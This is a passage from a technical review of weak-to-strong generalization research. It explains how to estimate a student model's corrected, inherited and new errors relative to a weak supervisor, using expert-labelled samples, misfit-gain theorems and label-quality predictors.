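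According to Wu and colleagues, the student in earlier linear studies from 2025 succeeds by making up for its supervisor's insufficient regularization. A supervisor that overfits its training data passes on random errors, and a student that learns a simpler pattern smooths some of them out. This agrees with Li and Cai's result that the student keeps the part of the error that it can represent. The random flips in the SciQ experiment disappeared for a similar reason.

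### Uneven groups can stop correction

More weak labels can help a student average out random errors, but they may not help if the labels are systematically biased. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies biases that arise when some groups are rare in the training data. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to use the background instead of the animal. This link between animal and background is a *spurious correlation*, and it fails for minority groups such as cows in deserts.

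In the linear model, both the supervisor and the student could learn the truth from enough correctly labelled data. The supervisor mixes up the animal and the background more than the student does, so it needs more examples. The outcome depends on the share of minority examples in the correctly labelled data that the supervisor trained on, and on their share in the unlabelled data that it then labels for the student.

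The student always beats its supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. The gain is larger when the two models represent the groups differently. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows. The squared difference is 0.01 for shares of 10% and 20%, and 0.16 for shares of 10% and 50%.

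Making the student's data more balanced therefore does not always help. If the supervisor trained on few minority examples, it will label that group poorly, and giving the student more minority examples also gives it more of these poor labels.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic regression problems and real classification tasks. They also propose a remedy that does not require knowing which group each example belongs to. After the usual training on weak labels, the student trains again on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss function designed to be less sensitive to wrong labels. This improved results across several image datasets and ten pairs of models.

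The loss function alone is probably not the cause, since Burns and colleagues tried the same loss on their tasks and found no improvement over ordinary training. But their experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a direct test.

In such cases, an error table for each group would be more informative than one for the whole test. A student could be five points more accurate than its supervisor on cows in pastures and five points less accurate on cows in deserts. If most of the test photographs showed cows in pastures, the student would still have a net gain overall.

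### New errors are the least reported

Most of these studies aimed to explain or increase a student's net gain, which doesn't require separate counts of corrected and new errors. Even for Lang and colleagues' film reviews and the 12 model pairs in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, readers have to estimate the cells from other figures.

New errors, where the student gets a question wrong that its supervisor got right, receive the least attention. Researchers call it imitation when a student repeats a supervisor's error and generalization when it corrects one, but they have no comparable term for new errors. The methods that reduce copying are also the most likely to cause them. The confidence loss can reinforce a student's wrong answer, a strict filter can remove the questions needed to learn a topic, and stopping training early can keep the student from learning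 some of what the supervisor gets right.

Measuring these effects would take little extra work because researchers already evaluate students on questions with true answers, often at several points during training. If they saved each answer, they could show whether a method's improvement came from correcting more of the weak supervisor's errors or from losing fewer right answers.

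## Estimating the cells with few or no true labels

Sorting saved answers into cells requires knowing the true answers. Developers who use weak supervision because nobody can write an answer key have only the supervisor's answers and the student's. Comparing these shows how often the two models agree, but not which of them is right.

On yes/no questions, a student that disagrees with its weak supervisor has either corrected an error or made a new one. Inherited errors are among the questions where the two agree. If they disagree on 15% of the questions, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 15 points below the supervisor's to 15 points above it. The answers alone cannot narrow this range, because reversing the true label of every disputed question would swap the corrections and the new errors without changing either model's answers.

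### Labelling a sample of the disagreements

A few true labels narrow the range quickly if they go to the right questions. Suppose both models answer 10,000 yes/no questions and disagree on 1,500. An expert answers 200 of these, drawn at random, and the student turns out to be right on 130 of them, or 65%. Scaling up gives:

Corrected errors = 0.65 × 1,500 = 975

New errors = 0.35 × 1,500 = 525

Net gain = (975 − 525) / 10,000 = 4.5 points

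The 95% margin on the net gain is about 2 points. Questions on which the two models agree don't affect the net gain, because the models are either both right or both wrong. If the expert had instead labelled 200 questions drawn from all 10,000, only about 30 would have been disagreements, and the margin would have been 5.3 points. Reducing it to about 2 points would have taken about 1,450 labels.

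Even fewer labels are needed to test whether the student is better than its supervisor. It is better if it is right on more than half of their disagreements. If it is right on 65% of them, about 85 labels give an 80% chance of detecting that it is better at the 5% significance level.

The expert has to be more reliable than the weak supervisor and should not see which model gave which answer. If the expert makes random mistakes on 10% of the labels, a gain of 4.5 points will look like 3.6. Mistakes that the expert shares with the supervisor are worse, because each one makes a corrected error look like a new one. With more than two possible answers, the expert has to answer each question independently instead of choosing between the two models' answers, since both may be wrong. The labels then divide the disagreements into C, N and D.

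### Dividing the labels between agreements and disagreements

Labelling disagreements gives no information about repeated errors. In the example, R could be anything from 0 to 8,500 questions, so the correction rate could be anything from 10% to 100%. Suppose the expert also labels 200 of the 8,500 agreements and finds that both models are wrong on 30 of them, or 15%. That completes the table:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
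|---|---|---|
| **Weak supervisor right** | 7,225 | 525 |
| **Weak supervisor wrong** | 975 | 1,275 |

The estimated accuracies are 77.5% for the supervisor and 82% for the student. The correction rate is 43% and the new-error rate is 7%.

The best way to divide the labels depends on which number matters most. With 400 labels in total, the 95% margins would be:

| Disagreements labelled | Agreements labelled | Net gain | Correction rate |
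|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | ±1.4 points | unknown |
| 300 | 100 | ±1.6 points | ±12 points |
| 200 | 200 | ±2.0 points | ±8.5 points |
| 100 | 300 | ±2.8 points | ±7.5 points |

An even split is a reasonable compromise here. For estimating the correction rate alone, the best split gives each group labels in proportion to √((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the share of disagreements that are corrected errors or the share of agreements that are repeated errors. In the example, that means labeling about 94 disagreements and 306 agreements. Nobody knows these shares in advance, so it makes sense to label perhaps 50 questions from each group first and then decide how to split the remaining labels.

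Counting rare repeated errors precisely takes many expert labels. If the expert found 4 errors in 200 agreements, the Wilson interval would run from 0.8% to 5.0%, or from about 70 to 430 of the 8,500. Sampling more heavily from questions where the models are unsure could turn up more of these errors, but the estimate would then need to give those questions less weight.

But the models' confidence cannot replace the labels. A model's *calibration error* is the gap between how confident it is and how often it is right. Yao and colleagues prove that as a student's probabilities approach its supervisor's, its calibration error also approaches the supervisor's. A student that closely copies a badly calibrated supervisor will therefore be badly calibrated too.

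### When disagreement guarantees a gain

Under some conditions, disagreement alone guarantees that the student is better than its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for models that predict numbers. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth, and disagreement, which they call *misfit*, as the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Their result is:

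Student error ≤ weak error − misfit

Since misfit can be measured without true labels, a developer who could rely on this inequality would know the minimum gain. It requires three things:

- The set of possible students is *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two possible students is also a possible student. This holds when training changes only the last linear layer of a network.
- The target is *realisable*, which means that one of the possible students is exactly right.
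- Training finds the possible student that is closest to the weak labels.

To see why the result follows, let *s* be the student's prediction, *w* the supervisor's and *y* the truth. Since *s* − *y* = (*s* − *w*) + (*w* − *y*), squaring and averaging gives:

Student error = weak error + misfit + 2 × average of (*s* − *w*)(*w* − *y*)

The last part is the *cross term*. It is negative when the student tends to move away from the supervisor in the direction of the truth. The result holds if the cross term is at most −2 × misfit, which takes four steps to show:

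1. Move the student a small fraction *t* of the way towards the truth, to *s* + *t*(*y* − *s*). Because the set is convex and contains the truth, this is also a possible student.
2. Its squared distance from the weak labels is misfit + 2*t* × average of (*s* − *w*)(*y* − *s*) + *t*² × student error.
3. This distance cannot be smaller than the misfit, because *s* was already the closest possible student. Letting *t* shrink towards zero shows that the average of (*s* − *w*)(*y* − *s*) cannot be negative.
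4. The average of (*s* − *w*)(*w* − *y*) equals −misfit minus the average from step 3, so it is at most −misfit.

When yes/no answers are coded as 1 and 0, the product (*s* − *w*)(*w* − *y*) in the cross term is −1 for a corrected error and 0 otherwise, so the equation becomes the table's identity, student error = weak error + disagreement − 2C. For such answers, a single new error is enough to break the guarantee. The proof fails at the first step because moving a student's "no" a tenth of the way towards "yes" gives 0.1, which is not a yes/no answer.

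Using probabilities instead of yes/no answers can make the set convex again, but the theorem then places no limit on new errors. In an invented example, 100 questions all have the true answer "yes", coded as 1. The supervisor gives a probability of 0.55 on 80 of them and 0.10 on the other 20, so it gets 80 right. The student can only give every question the same probability, and it learns the supervisor's average, 0.46. Its squared error is 0.292, compared with the supervisor's 0.324, and the difference equals the misfit, 0.032. But 0.46 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the student answers "no" to all 100 questions, correcting none of the supervisor's 20 errors and making 80 new ones.

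In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The match was looser on a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, where the student's error was higher than the weak error minus the misfit with all eight supervisors, by 0.04 to 0.17 (in the largest case, 1.07 against 0.90). A second theorem allows for such differences when no possible student is exactly right or when weak labels are limited. Even so, the student with the lowest weak error minus misfit also had the lowest true error. This could be a useful way to choose between students, but computing the weak error requires true labels.

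Charikar and colleagues also had the better model supervise the worse one, and the misfit then matched how much less accurate the student was than its supervisor. The same thing happened when the smaller model supervised the larger one and there was little pretraining data, because the larger model had learned a worse representation. A developer without true labels could therefore mistake a loss for a gain, especially if they assumed that the larger model was stronger.

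### Extending the result to classification

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the labelled answer a low probability. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to *Bregman divergences*, a family of measures that includes both squared distance and KL divergence. In the classification version, the student's cross-entropy on the true labels is lower than the supervisor's by at least the KL divergence between the two models.

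The set of students must still be convex and the target realisable. Training must also minimise reverse KL, which delayed copying in the planted-error experiments, instead of the forward KL used in standard training. Ordinary classifiers do not form a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju use a weighted average of *k* classifiers built on the same strong model. This adds an error term that shrinks as *k* grows. In their experiments, the gain tracked the misfit well with *k* at about 100.

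Xu and colleagues remove the need for convexity and realisability by averaging over many possible supervisors and students:

Expected gain ≥ expected misfit − leftover term

For squared loss, the leftover term is twice the typical distance between the student and the truth, multiplied by the typical distance between the student and the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it. The first distance is unknown without true labels, so a large misfit does not show that the gain is positive. Neither extension limits new errors.

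### Imitating a supervisor that is missing something

A small disagreement doesn't guarantee success either. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyses a student network that learns from a teacher network, where the teacher is an imperfect version of the true function. The true function depends on a factor that the teacher lacks, and one parameter sets how much this factor matters.

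Increasing this parameter provably has no effect on the student's training or its distance from the teacher, but the student's distance from the truth keeps rising, and rises faster when the true function is more complex. The missing factor never influences the labels, so better imitation cannot recover it. In a table of answers, the equivalent would be repeated errors replacing kept answers while agreement with the teacher stays the same.

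Hara and Hino distinguish this from the case where the student is too small to imitate its teacher. A developer can detect that problem without true labels, because the student's distance from the teacher stays large. Their analysis covers ordinary distillation, with a student that learns only from the teacher, whereas a strong pretrained model may already have learned the factor its supervisor lacks.

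### Identical data, opposite gains

Li and Cai show that the missing information can reverse the answer to whether training a student was worthwhile. In their example, each question has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each of which is randomly +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can use only *u* and *z*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. There are two possible worlds, with opposite true values:

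| | Truth is *u*/2 + *v* | Truth is −*u*/2 − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

The student differs from the supervisor only in that it drops *v*. This loses something the supervisor had right in the first world and removes a mistake in the second. The questions and both models' predictions are identical in the two worlds, so any method that uses only unlabelled data will get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of them. The inequality of Charikar and colleagues doesn't apply here because the truth depends on *v*, which the student cannot use, so the target is not realisable. If it did apply, it would guarantee a gain of at least 1, since the misfit is 1 in both worlds.

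The example also has a second supervisor with the opposite gains, 3 in the first world and −1 in the second. If a developer combines the two supervisors' labels, the best weight for the first supervisor is 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other.

A few clean labels resolve the uncertainty because only one part of the gain depends on the truth:

Gain = average of *w*² − average of *s*² − 2 × average of *y*(*w* − *s*)

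Unlabelled data give the first two averages, which are 6 and 5. The last average is +1 in the first world, so the gain there is 1 − 2 = −1. It is −1 in the second, where the gain is 1 + 2 = 3. In this example, a single error-free label is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the product *y*(*w* − *s*) is always positive in the first and always negative in the second.

In general, a developer has to average this product over several labelled questions. The number of labels needed grows with the noise in the labels and with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming the sign of a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels. The product is zero on questions where *w* and *s* are equal, just as agreements can be ignored when estimating the net gain on yes/no questions.

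Li and Cai also ran simulations to find how many labels are needed to get the sign right for several supervisors at once, with at most a 10% chance of any mistake. About 100 to 110 labels were enough for 2 to 256 supervisors when the unknown part of the gain was the same for all of them. When the unknown parts were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

The theory covers linear learners trained with squared loss, with the same learning rule for every supervisor, and all the experiments use synthetic data. These numbers should therefore not be used to plan an evaluation of a finetuned language model.

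### Predicting which weak labels are right

Another approach is to train a model to predict which weak labels are right. On yes/no questions, such a predictor could in principle estimate the whole table. When the weak label is right, the student keeps a correct answer by agreeing with it and makes a new error by disagreeing. When the weak label is wrong, the student repeats the error by agreeing and corrects it by disagreeing.

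The filter in *Trust Functions* is a predictor of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The weak supervisor answers questions from a dataset with known answers, and the researchers mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. They save the supervisor's internal activations from its last layer, at the final token of each answer.
3. A small neural network learns to predict from these activations whether the answer was right.
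4. The network scores the supervisor's answers to unlabelled questions, and the student trains on those with the highest scores.

The *AUC* in this table is the area under the ROC curve, with right and wrong labels in place of "yes" and "no" items. Guessing would give 0.5:

| Task | Predictor trained on | Predictor applied to | AUC | Right labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MMLU | Five other datasets | 0.92 | 98% |
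| Mathematics | MATH | Omni-MATH | 0.83 | 69% |
| Chess | Lichess puzzles | Other Lichess puzzles | 0.91 | 95% |

When Qwen3-0.6B supervised Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions, the student's average accuracy rose from 79.4% before training to 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% with filtered weak labels and 87.0% with the same number of true labels. On chess, however, OLMo2-13B solved 41.5% of puzzles after training on filtered labels and 54.5% after training on true ones.

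The multiple-choice AUC may be too optimistic. For the Qwen3 supervisor, it was at least 0.997 on the two ARC datasets and OpenBookQA, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. MMLU's public training collection includes material from ARC and OpenBookQA, so overlapping questions could explain the near-perfect scores. The two lower figures are probably a better guide to performance on new questions.

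The predictor needs many true labels from another source. On chess, its AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The labelled questions also need the same format as the new ones. A predictor trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

Choosing a cut-off score can also require true labels from the target task. For chess, the researchers used 3,000 labelled puzzles to find a cut-off that would keep the share of wrong labels below 10%. This cut-off kept 16% of the weak labels, and the share of wrong ones stayed below 10% on separate puzzles. But the statistical guarantee did not account for the number of cut-offs they had tried. After correcting for this, the lowest limit they could guarantee was about 15%.

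The accuracy of the retained labels is a poor estimate of the supervisor's overall accuracy, because the filter favours easy questions. With Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor, the filter kept 239 of the 335 easiest Omni-MATH problems but only 14 of 890 in a much harder group. To estimate the cells, one would need the scores for all questions, treating each score as the probability that the weak label is right.

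The scores would still need checking, especially on disagreements. They depend only on the supervisor's activations, so they don't reflect the fact that a stronger model gave a different answer, which is often a sign that the weak label is wrong. In the example with 10,000 questions, scores that were 10 points too high on the disagreements would make the estimated net gain 3 points too low.

A labelled sample can correct this bias. Suppose the average score is 0.46 over all 1,500 disagreements and 0.44 over the 200 that the expert labelled. The supervisor was right on 70 of those 200, or 35%, so the scores were 9 points too high on average. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.46 gives 0.37, or 555 new errors and 945 corrected ones, for a net gain of 3.9 points. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*, and Li and Cai use a version of it. If the scores separate right labels from wrong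 ones well, the corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the 200 labels alone. The same method works for agreements, where it could save more labels because repeated errors are often rare.
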